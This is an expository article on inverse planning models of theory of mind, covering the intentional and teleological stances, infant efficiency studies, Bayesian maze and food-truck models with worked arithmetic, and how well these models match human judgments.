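# Inverse planning models of theory of mind, and whether predicting agents requires an internal planner

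## Goals, plans and the prediction of behaviour

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states. Psychologists have studied it in adults, children and other animals since the late 1970s. Some of them now model it mathematically as inverse planning, in which an observer infers the goals and beliefs that would have led a person to plan the actions observed.

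At the end of a rainy working day, a man in his coat walks towards the street door, looks out through the glass and turns back. A colleague at a nearby desk knows, without being told, that he will fetch his umbrella from his office and leave. She assumes he has a goal, a state of the world he is trying to bring about, which here is being at home and dry. She also assumes he has beliefs, things he takes to be true, including that it is raining and that his umbrella is in his office. Finally, she assumes he weighs effort against discomfort and would rather walk thirty steps back than get soaked.

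A planner is a process that takes a goal and a model of the world, compares courses of action by their consequences, and selects one. If the man at the door used a planner, he compared walking out without an umbrella with going back for it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the man's policy might be to turn back nine times in ten when it is raining and he has no umbrella, and almost always to walk out when he has one. A planner can produce this policy, but the man could also follow it from habit, without comparing the consequences of his actions.

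Working out a policy requires a description of the task, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in (where the man is, whether it is raining, whether he has the umbrella), the actions open to him, the transitions (the probability that an action leads from one state to another), and the rewards or costs along the way. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how he got there. In a plain MDP, he sees the whole state. If he cannot see from the door whether the umbrella is still in his office, the task is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). MDPs can describe many kinds of task. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use the example of golf, where the state includes the ball's position and the score, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each stroke has a cost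 of one.

The reasoning so far runs from goals to actions, but the colleague has to infer the goal from the action she sees. She can do this with Bayes' rule, which states that the probability of an explanation given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. Suppose (the figures are invented) that she initially thinks there is one chance in ten that he has left something behind. A man who has left something behind turns round at the door 80 times in 100, and a man who has everything does so once in 100. The two products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so when he turns round, the probability that he has forgotten something rises from 10 per cent to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.009), or about 90 per cent. She could infer almost nothing from his walk towards the door, since he would have done that in either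 case.

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals or beliefs from its actions by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how the agent plans. That model supplies the 80 and the 1. If the man's office were ten floors up, the lift broken and the rain only a drizzle, going back for an umbrella would not be worth the effort, and a sensible onlooker would guess that he had forgotten his keys. Baker and colleagues compare inverse planning to vision, where the brain infers a scene from an image. In both cases, the evidence fits more than one explanation. In their example, a woman in the street pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand.

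### The expectation of efficiency

The central assumption of these models is that observers expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, given what those agents believe. This assumption predates the mathematics, and Baker and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra.

Dennett wrote about the intentional stance as early as *Intentional Systems* (1971) and laid out the method in *True Believers* (1981). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid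 helium, the prediction requires physics again. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett adds that, as a working rule, the predictor should attribute to the agent all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, the man looked through the glass, so he knows that it is raining. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. The predictor should also start by assuming that the agent is ideally rational, and revise that assumption downwards as circumstances dictate.

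Dennett argues that the intentional strategy works on people almost all the time, and also on clams, chess computers and thermostats. He concludes that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense of the word. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds of a system "whatever its innards". So for Dennett, we can predict a system's behaviour successfully without assuming anything about its internal machinery. The strategy works on a thermostat, for example, even though a thermostat does not consider the consequences of what it does.

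It is less clear what the predictor has to do. The last step of Dennett's strategy is "a little practical reasoning" from the attributed beliefs and desires to what the agent ought to do. Taken literally, this means the predictor works out the agent's decision. But Dennett also remarks that people use the strategy so habitually and effortlessly that they overlook it, and an effortless answer could just as well come from memory as from reasoning.

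Gergely and Csibra proposed a simpler account, the teleological stance. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that an infant can make sense of an action by relating it to the end state it leads to and the physical constraints of the situation. Under the principle of rational action, a goal explains an action if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that goal within those constraints. These explanations don't refer to beliefs or desires. For example, "to get to the other side" explains why a chicken crossed the road with only a future state of the world, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken.

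The two stances give the same predictions as long as the agent's beliefs are true. They differ when somebody has borrowed the man's umbrella without telling him. Going back will not get him the umbrella, so an observer who reasons only about the real state of the world cannot justify the action. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children add beliefs and desires to their scheme to handle such cases. The child still assumes that the agent is rational, but supplies a fictional world, the one the agent believes in, where the action makes sense. Csibra and Gergely compare this to the step from real to complex numbers, which mathematicians took so that every number could have a square root. Their later paper, *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), holds that infants and adults use the same principle and differ only in the states they apply it to.

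### The shape that jumped

This line of work started with evidence from Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They reasoned that a better test of whether a baby attributes goals is whether it can work out what a rational agent will do next in a new situation, because a baby could recognise an agent, or point at things to get them, without attributing a goal.

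In one experiment, 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a computer animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed two endings. In one, the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, which was more efficient but new to the infants. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so they should look longer at the straight path if they had only memorised the movement, and longer at the jump if they had understood it as a way of getting to the large circle.

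The infants looked longer at the jump. Csibra (2003) reports this result in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, along with a follow-up that extended it to nine-month-olds. He also describes a control in which other infants first saw the rectangle standing behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, so the jump was pointless from the start. These infants then saw the same two endings but did not look longer at the jump. If the first group had looked longer simply because they disliked jumping circles, the control group would have done so too.

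The follow-up, *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), tested another possibility, that infants attribute goals to anything that sets itself in motion. Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues removed the evidence that the circle moved by itself and found the same pattern. They concluded that infants start from a principle about actions rather than a list of cues that identify agents.

Later experiments showed that infants can infer whichever of the three elements is missing. Csibra describes an animation in which a big ball chases a small one, detours around a gap too narrow for it, and never catches the small ball. When the gap widened, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the detour, so they had apparently inferred a goal that they never saw it achieve. Efficiency also matters when the agent is a person. In one study, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light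 by touching it with her forehead. Most did not copy her if she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, as if they understood that she used her head only because her hands were occupied, while their own were free.

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, point out that infants could pass the original test without considering cost. They might hold a few general rules, such as that agents move in straight lines unless something solid is in the way. They might also learn during the experiment that this agent is efficient, or just notice that the circle jumps only high enough to clear the obstacle. Liu and Spelke therefore showed 20 six-month-olds a ball that jumped over barriers 6, 5 and 3 units high, and then over a 1-unit barrier, which it cleared with either a low jump or a high one. No straight path was available,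 so a rule about straight lines could not help. The infants looked at the needlessly high jump for 16.2 seconds on average, against 11.4 for the low one, even though they had seen a jump of that height before and never one so low.

That first result does not rule out the last of the simpler explanations. Every efficient jump in the experiment, including the new low one, cleared its barrier by the same 3.5 units, so an infant who had learned that margin would have reacted in the same way. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. In it, the ball had previously jumped with nothing in its path, but the infants still expected it to take the efficient route over the new barrier.

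Researchers who accept the principle of rational action disagree about whether infants also attribute mental states. Gergely and colleagues put "intentional stance" in the title of the 1995 paper, but three years later Csibra and Gergely argued that the result required no attribution of beliefs or desires. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) argue, by contrast, that humans are born with a system for reasoning about mental states. *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy* (Jacob and Gergely, 2012) reviews looking-time studies that favour early belief attribution. In one of them, 15-month-olds looked longer when a person with a false belief about a toy's location reached for the box that held it.

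### Does predicting a planner take planning?

The infants expected the action that a planner would have chosen, but they did not necessarily run a planner to predict it. To judge which action is most efficient, an observer would need to know how bodies move and how much effort each movement takes. Infants do not know this, and in *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely allow that they may approximate the judgment using the length of a path or the number of steps in a sequence. Infants who rely on such shortcuts will sometimes expect a person to do something anatomically impossible because it looks shorter. Csibra and Gergely nevertheless argue that the rule "agents take the shortest path" is not a complete account. A path can only be the shortest path to a particular place, so the rule already includes a goal, and infants do not always expect the shorter route if it means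 squeezing through a narrow opening.

It is equally uncertain how the colleague in the corridor makes her prediction. She may take the man's goal and situation, compare the consequences of walking out and going back, and predict whichever comes out better. Comparing alternative actions in this way when the answer is needed is run-time planning. According to simulation theory, she does it by running her own decision-making on his beliefs and desires. Or she may have watched so many people turn back at doors that the answer comes straight from a learned mapping, which approximates a planner's output without comparing actions at the time. This is called amortised planning because the computation done during learning is spread over many later uses. A cue-based predictor would be cruder still, going directly from a surface feature, such as the direction in which he is walking, to a goal or an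 action. According to theory-theory, she applies a body of knowledge about how minds work, for example that people dislike getting wet and will go back for things that are near. It is debatable whether applying such knowledge to an unfamiliar case is an alternative to planning or a way of doing it.

Counting how often an agent chooses something does not explain how even five-year-olds judge its preferences. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes a puppet that chose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies when the cookies were nearer. Counting choices would give a tie, but five-year-olds said that the puppet preferred crackers, so they had taken distance into account. This result rules out the counting rule, but it does not show whether the children used a planner or a good stored approximation of one, since either would give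 their answer.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also insist that their account describes how people *think* others decide, which may differ from how others actually decide. The man may have turned back purely from habit while the colleague predicted this by planning, or he may have deliberated at length while she used a rule of thumb. Evidence about whether the agent plans therefore need not bear on whether the predictor plans, or vice versa.

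Whether predicting agents requires an internal planner affects what understanding another person involves and where it should fail. An observer who uses her own decision-making to predict someone else will tend to go wrong where that person's knowledge or tastes differ from hers, while one who relies on stored patterns should have trouble in situations unlike any she has met. The question also affects what can be inferred about a machine from its accurate predictions. If predicting planners requires planning, then a system trained only to predict human behaviour that becomes very good at it contains a process that can take a goal and a model of the world and return what to do, even though nobody set out to build one. If an approximation is enough, the system's accuracy alone would not show that it contains such a process.

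## How inverse planning works, step by step

The chances of the man at the door turning round, 80 in 100 and 1 in 100, were invented for the example. An inverse planning model calculates such probabilities by solving the agent's planning problem under each candidate goal. Baker and colleagues set out the standard version in 2009 for a small circle moving through a maze, and the later models described here follow the same order of steps.

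### From a maze to action probabilities

The maze is a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall in it and three possible goals, A, B and C. Baker and colleagues turn it into an MDP by specifying its states, actions, transitions and costs. The state includes the positions of the walls, the goals and the agent, but only the agent moves, so states differ only in which square it occupies. The agent can stay put or move one square in any of eight compass directions unless a wall is in the way, and every allowed move succeeds. A step along a row or column costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Standing still also costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The costs stop when it reaches its goal.

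The planner takes one candidate goal, say A, and works out how good each action is in each square. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by building on the solutions to shorter ones. A itself has a value of 0, because an agent standing there has nothing left to pay. The squares beside it have values of about −1, those one step further out about −2, and so on, with the numbers falling faster where a wall forces a detour. The algorithm, called value iteration, sweeps over the grid again and again, updating each square from its neighbours until the values stop changing. The value of an action is then the value of the place it leads to, minus the cost of the step:

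Q(s, a, g) = −C(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, g)

Here s is the current square, a the action, g the goal, C(a) the cost of the action, and V(s′, g) the value of the next square, s′. The sum matters only when an action can have several outcomes, as a golf shot can. In the maze, each action leads to only one next square.

A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. An observer who expected perfection would be stuck the first time somebody took a step that suited none of the candidate goals, since all of them would then have a probability of zero. The model therefore assumes softmax choice:

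P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g))

Suppose the goal lies three squares to the east along a corridor. Going east has a value of −3, standing still −4 and going west −5. With β = 1, the agent goes east with probability 0.67, stands still with probability 0.24 and goes west with probability 0.09. With β = 2, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. These values assume that the agent makes no mistakes on later steps. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) accounts for future mistakes, so its values are somewhat lower than a count of steps suggests.

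The planner outputs a policy for goal A, which is a table with the probability of each action in each square. It then does the same for B and C. With 153 squares and nine actions, the three tables have at most 4,131 entries.

### From actions to goals, and back to actions

The model now applies Bayes' rule to the actions it has observed:

(1) P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

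The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has moved. The term before it is the likelihood, which the model computes by looking up each observed step in the table for that goal and multiplying the entries together. The model multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior, then scales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed steps.

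To predict what the agent will do next, the model averages the predictions for the different goals, weighting each by its posterior:

(2) P(Actions′ | Actions, Environment) = Σ P(Actions′ | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Actions, Environment)

The sum is over the goals, and Actions′ stands for the future actions. The planner supplies P(Actions | Goal, Environment) in (1) and P(Actions′ | Goal, Environment) in (2), and the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition.

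The planner therefore has to run once for each candidate goal, however many steps the observer watches. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model by Ullman and colleagues in which a robot and a living cube of cheese move about a kitchen. The cheese may want either of two tiles, the robot may want either tile or neither, and the robot may care about the cheese's success to any of five degrees, from strongly hostile to strongly helpful. The program runs value iteration for each of the resulting 30 hypotheses. After each observed action, it only has to multiply the 30 probabilities by the matching likelihoods and rescale them. *MDP planning and inverse planning*, a web page of working code for a similar maze, stores the planner's action values for reuse.

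As long as the maze stays the same, the model plans once and then reuses the stored policies. But if somebody blocks a passage, the best move may change even in squares far from it, so the planner has to run again for every goal.

### A wall with a gap

Several of the mazes in the 2009 paper have a wall with a gap in it. In this example, which uses invented distances, an agent can reach either of two goals by going around the end of the wall or through the gap. For goal A, the route around the wall takes 7 steps and the route through the gap takes 8. For goal B, the same routes take 9 and 6 steps. To keep the arithmetic short, the example applies softmax to the choice between whole routes instead of to each step.

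The agent goes around. With β = 1, the probabilities of that choice are:

P(around | A) = e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸) = 0.73

P(around | B) = e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁶) = 0.05

If the two goals were equally likely at first, P(A | around) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05) = 0.94. The observer is now fairly sure that the agent wants A, although the agent's route leads to both goals.

Now suppose that the gap is closed. The agent walks the same path, but going around is now the only way to reach either goal, so its probability is 1 under both and the posterior stays at 0.5. The posterior differs from the open-gap case only because the agent had no short cut available. Baker and colleagues call this a counterfactual inference: with the gap open, the agent would have used the short cut if it had been heading for B.

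The strength of the inference depends on the length of the route the agent did not take. If an obstacle behind the gap lengthened that route to B from 6 steps to 9, an agent heading for B would have no reason to prefer either route, and P(A | around) would fall to 0.59. If it lengthened the route to 10 steps, the gap would be one step worse than going around for both goals, and the agent's choice would not be evidence for either goal. B's greater distance does not affect the inference, because someone who wants B has to walk the extra distance. It would count against B only if the prior favoured nearby goals.

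The observer's inference therefore has to depend on the length of a path the agent didn't take, though in this maze a stored rule such as "people who ignore a short cut are not going where it leads" would give roughly the same answer.

The model can also predict the agent's next move. Suppose an agent heading for A turns left beyond the wall with probability 0.9, and one heading for B with probability 0.1. Equation (2) gives the probability of a left turn as 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 ≈ 0.85.

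The parameter β controls how much the observer learns from a single choice, because it multiplies the difference in cost between the routes:

| β | P(around \| A) | P(around \| B) | P(A \| around) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 | above 0.99 |

At β = 0 the agent picks its route at random, so the observer learns nothing about its goal. At β = 2 an agent heading for B would almost never go around, so one choice is nearly enough to identify the goal. An observer who overestimates β will mistake a careless agent's choice for strong evidence about its goal.

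If the agent had gone through the gap instead, the evidence for B would have been weaker. At β = 1 the posterior for B would be 0.78, since an agent heading for A loses only one step by using the gap.

### One goal, changing goals and subgoals

Now suppose the agent goes around the wall and then turns right, towards B. With the same figures, a right turn has a probability of 0.1 if the goal is A and 0.9 if it is B. The observer has good evidence for A followed by good evidence for B, and her conclusion depends on what kinds of goals she thinks agents have. Baker and colleagues compare three versions of the model, M1, M2 and M3, with different priors over goals. The three versions correspond, in order, to the three explanations for why the woman turned round in the street.

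In M1, the agent has one goal and pursues it until it gets there. Since the goal cannot change, early and late steps count equally. In the example, the probability of A falls from 0.94 to about 0.63, so A is still the more probable goal after the agent has turned towards B. M1 can explain departures from an efficient path only as noise. It therefore needs a low β to fit the path of an agent that wanders, but a low β makes its inferences about more efficient agents poor.

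M2 allows the agent to switch to another goal after each action, with probability γ. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the agent switches goals after passing the wall and before turning. The probability that it wants A then drops to 0.94 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.72. The right turn reduces it to 0.22, which makes B the more probable goal. With γ = 0, M2 is the same as M1. As γ rises, older actions lose their influence on the estimate more quickly.

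M2 can also use later steps to revise its estimate of the agent's goal at an earlier moment. The revised estimate combines evidence from the steps before and after that moment. M1 allows only one goal for the whole path, so its estimate is the same for every moment.

When γ is at its maximum, the model treats each step as if the agent had just picked a new goal at random. Baker and colleagues use this extreme version, called H, to represent a simple cue-based heuristic that the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards. H doesn't use earlier moves, but as a special case of M2 it still takes its action probabilities from the planner. Comparing H with M2 can therefore show whether people combine evidence over a whole path, but not whether they could infer goals without a planner.

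M3 keeps a single final goal but allows a subgoal, a place the agent means to pass through on the way. The prior probability of having a subgoal is κ, and when κ = 0 the model reduces to M1. (The 2007 paper swaps the numbering of M2 and M3.) A long enough list of subgoals will fit any path exactly, but Bayes' rule limits this overfitting because the prior probability is spread over many possible subgoals, so each one gets only a small share.

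Baker and colleagues illustrate the point with someone walking home from work. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the grocer's takes 13, and the prior probability that the person plans to stop there is 1 in 100. At β = 1, a person who only wants to get home will go past the shop about 5 per cent of the time, while one who needs groceries always will. After one detour, the probability of a planned stop is 18 per cent. If the person takes the same detour the next day, it rises to 82 per cent, and after a third day in a row it reaches 99 per cent.

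Subgoals may also explain the responses of infants who watched a circle jump when nothing was in its way. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2006) tested their model on a version of those animations. When an obstacle had made the curved path efficient, the model assigned a high probability to a straight path once the way was clear. When the curved path had been pointless from the start, the model inferred that the agent wanted to pass through a particular point and assigned almost equal probabilities to the curved and straight paths, which fits the infants' looking times.

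### Adding beliefs

All of these versions assume that the agent can see the whole maze, so they cannot represent someone who goes to the library on a Sunday because he does not know it is closed. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) replaced the MDP with a POMDP to handle such cases, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) developed the model further.

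The main example is a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. As he leaves his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

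The model represents the student's mind in three stages:

- **Percept.** The student sees whatever is in his line of sight. In the 2011 version there is also a small chance that he fails to notice something.
- **Belief update.** His belief is a probability for each possible state of the world, here whether the far spot holds the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or nothing. He revises it by Bayes' rule. If he began with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a clear view of the Lebanese truck changes these to 0, 1 and 0.
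- **Plan.** He chooses actions by softmax, given his current beliefs and the reward he expects from each truck, less a small cost for every step.

Bayes' rule thus appears twice, once when the student learns about the campus and once when the observer learns about the student. For a single action, the observer's inference is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

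B₀ and B₁ are the student's beliefs before and after looking, and B stands for the pair. D is his desires, P his percept, S the actual situation and A his action. The terms on the right-hand side are, from right to left, the observer's prior, the percept, the belief update and the plan. The planner supplies only Pr(A | B₁, D), but it now has to plan for someone who may be wrong about the world and can learn more by moving.

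Some invented figures show how beliefs and desires work together. Suppose the Mexican truck is worth 100 to the student, the Korean 60 and the Lebanese 20, and each step subtracts 1. The Korean truck is 4 steps from his office, so stopping there is worth 56. He can see the far spot from a corner 10 steps from the office. From that corner, the far spot is 3 steps further on and the Korean truck is 6 steps back. If he walks to the corner and the Mexican truck is there, he gets 100 − 13 = 87. If it is not, he goes back to the Korean truck and gets 60 − 16 = 44. Walking to the corner is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 28 per cent.

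If the Mexican truck were worth only 70 to him, the chance would have to be above 92 per cent. So when the observer sees him walk past the Korean truck, she has to judge his desire and his belief together. He may want Mexican food very much, be nearly certain that it is there, or be somewhere in between. He then saw the Lebanese truck and turned back, so she can rule out a strong preference for Lebanese food.

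In the model, the student looks round the corner because what he sees there may lead him to a better lunch, and he has no separate desire to find things out. Baker and colleagues point out that if the wall had a window closer to him than the corner, the model would sometimes predict that he goes to the window first.

This extension requires far more planning. The 2011 version considers seven possible rewards for each of the three trucks, which makes 343 combinations, and solves a separate POMDP for each combination. In another set of scenarios from 2017, the observer cannot see the food at all. Afghani, Burmese and Colombian carts stand in three places, and the observer must work out which is where by watching someone who prefers them in that order. The carts can be arranged in six ways, and the Afghani and Burmese carts may each be open or closed, so there are 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible worlds.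 The model computes a plan for each world and each initial belief the agent might hold. With ten possible initial beliefs, that would be 240 plans. Each is a contingent plan, which specifies what to do after everything the agent might see on the way.

In one scenario, the agent can see the north cart from the start, walks until it can also see the west cart, and then returns to the north cart. The model infers that the Burmese cart is in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. If the Afghani cart had been open in the north, the agent would not have left. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, the agent would have gone on to look for the Afghani cart in the east. So the Afghani cart must be in the west and closed. The agent settled for the north cart without checking the east, which makes sense only if the north cart was its second choice.

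Solving POMDPs exactly is intractable in general, so Baker and colleagues used approximate methods even for these small worlds. The computation that planning requires is one reason other researchers have built observer models that plan less.

### Costs and rewards that differ between people

In the maze models, the agent already has a goal and every step has the same cost for everyone. The naive utility calculus of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also covers how people choose goals and differ in what they find difficult. In this account, observers assume that other people choose the plan with the highest utility, which is the reward they expect from the outcome minus the cost of the actions needed to get it. Observers also assume that people do nothing if every plan has negative utility. As in the wall-and-gap example, softmax choice applies to whole plans, which allows for misjudgments between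 plans of similar value. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer both the costs and the rewards.

A choice reveals more about what someone wants when it takes effort. Climbing to a high shelf for an orange shows that a person really wants it, whereas picking one up from the table shows little. A refusal is more informative when the orange is easy to get, because someone who won't take one within reach probably doesn't like oranges, while someone who won't climb for one may just dislike climbing.

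If the observer already knows the rewards, she can infer the costs. In one experiment, five-year-olds met one puppet that preferred crackers to cookies and another that liked both equally. With the crackers on a high box and the cookies on a low one, both puppets took cookies. When the children were asked which puppet could not climb, they chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

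An observer cannot fully separate costs from rewards by watching behaviour alone. A man who takes the long way home may want something at the end of it, or he may enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails to explain the behaviour.

### Plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning

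Computer scientists were working on the same problem decades earlier, calling it plan recognition. Schank and Abelson (1977) and Kautz and Allen (1986) described activities as hierarchies of goals and subtasks, and used logic to find the goals that would explain a person's actions. Logic alone has difficulty with ambiguous evidence because it can list the possible goals but cannot rank them. A chef who asks for two eggs, for example, could be making a frittata or a soufflé.

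Charniak and Goldman (1991) and others added probabilities, which made ranking possible. But as Baker and colleagues point out, these systems required the probability of each action under each goal, which the programmer had to supply or estimate from a large body of observed behaviour. In inverse planning, the planner calculates these probabilities from the layout of the environment and the assumption that the agent is roughly rational.

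That approach is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method that Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from an agent's actions. It assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility and looks for a utility function that would explain the agent's behaviour.

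Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes all actions equally good if they have no cost, so it fits any behaviour. In their 2006 paper, Baker and colleagues considered inverse reinforcement learning perhaps the closest existing method to human reasoning about intentions, but argued that people consider a much narrower range of possibilities. People usually assume that an agent wants to reach an object or another agent, perhaps by a particular route. The priors in M1, M2 and M3 are attempts to describe that narrower range.

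The same paper criticises methods that learn an agent's policy from observation. These methods can recognise goals and predict actions in a fixed environment, but they need many observations, and their predictions fail when the environment changes and the agent has to adapt. A program trained on a thousand walks around a solid wall would have no data on what people do when there is a gap in it, whereas a planner would need only the new map. This objection is strong against learning one policy for one maze, but weaker against a system trained on thousands of different mazes, which might learn how policies change with the position of the walls.

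## How closely the models match human judgments

An inverse planning model assigns a probability to every goal at every step, so researchers can compare these probabilities with the ratings of people who watch the same scene. They usually report the correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most researchers also cross-validate by setting the model's adjustable parameters, such as β, on some scenes and calculating the correlation on others. This way, fitting the quirks of particular scenes doesn't raise the correlation of a model with many parameters.

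### Goals in a maze

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with their mazes in 2009. In the first, 16 people watched a small circle move and stop before it reached a goal. The instructions described the circle as an intelligent alien that could pass through walls only where there were gaps. At each stop, people chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. Goals A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, but goal C's position, the wall and the alien's path varied across 99 scenes.

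In the second experiment, 16 people watched longer stretches of the same paths and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips to the same goal from different starting points. After each trip they saw two routes from a new starting point, one direct and one passing through a possible subgoal, and rated which the alien was more likely to take.

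The table gives the cross-validated correlations. M1 assumes one fixed goal, M2 lets the goal change, M3 allows a subgoal, and H uses only the latest move.

| What people judged | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alien's current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Its goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Its next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

M1 and M3 did badly in the second experiment because they give the same answer for every moment on a path, but people's answers changed along the way. In the third, M1 failed because it always predicts the direct route. M2 and H, which Baker and colleagues had to extend for this task, treat a detour as a change of mind and so predict more of them. M3 correctly predicted that people would become surer of a subgoal when the detour was long, and when the alien kept passing through the same place from different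 starting points.

Because the best version depended on the task, Baker and colleagues tested whether it could be identified without people's ratings, rather than chosen afterwards to fit them. They calculated how probable each version made the aliens' paths. In all three experiments, the version that made the paths most probable also best matched the ratings. The researchers suggest that people, too, settle on the kind of goal that best explains what they are watching.

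H came within 0.01 of M2 in the first experiment, but it is a special case of M2 and still uses the planner's costs. If a solid wall stands between the alien and B, the shortest path to B may first lead away from B. H counts a step along that path as evidence for B, while a predictor that used only the direction of motion would count it as evidence against B. The near tie therefore shows only that the latest move was usually about as informative as the whole path.

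A small group of scenes separated H from M2. In these, the wall had a gap, and by the tenth step the alien had passed the wall and was making moves that suited goals A and B equally well. If it had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. M1, M2 and M3 did the same, but H did not take the skipped gap into account and rated the two goals about equal. If the alien then turned towards B at the eleventh step, people switched to B. M2 and H also switched, but M3 did so only weakly and M1 still favoured A, so only M2 matched people at both steps.

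All of H's large errors occurred in these scenes. The difference between 0.97 and 0.96 was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but the pattern at the tenth and eleventh steps is better evidence that people combine information over the whole path.

### Food trucks and hidden carts

The 2017 experiments included a rival model with no planner. In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 73 scenes like the one in which a student walks past the Korean truck and looks round the corner. People rated how much the student liked each truck and what he believed was in the far parking spot when he set out. Baker and colleagues had made 78 scenes but left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have acted as the student did in them.

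The study compared the full model with three others. In the true-belief model, the student always knows where the trucks are. In the no-cost model, walking takes him no effort. The motion heuristic is a cue-based predictor that converts the student's movement towards each place directly into ratings, using weights fitted to people's answers.

In the second experiment, 176 people used the agent's path to judge which of the six arrangements of the hidden carts was the real one. The table gives the cross-validated correlations for both experiments.

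| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True-belief model | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No-cost model | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Two of the rival models failed on beliefs because of what they assume about the student. The true-belief model cannot represent a student who is wrong about what is at the far spot. In the no-cost model, walking takes no effort, so he might look round the corner whatever he expected to find there, and his walk reveals little about his expectations.

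The motion heuristic, however, predicted belief judgments almost exactly as well as the full model. The belief question concerned only the far spot, and someone who walks towards a hidden place usually thinks it holds something worth having, so a rule based on direction can capture much of the pattern in these judgments. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions were poorly calibrated. They covered too narrow a range and mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within each. Such predictions can correlate highly with human judgments if they put scenes in the right cluster, even if they don't distinguish between scenes in the same cluster.

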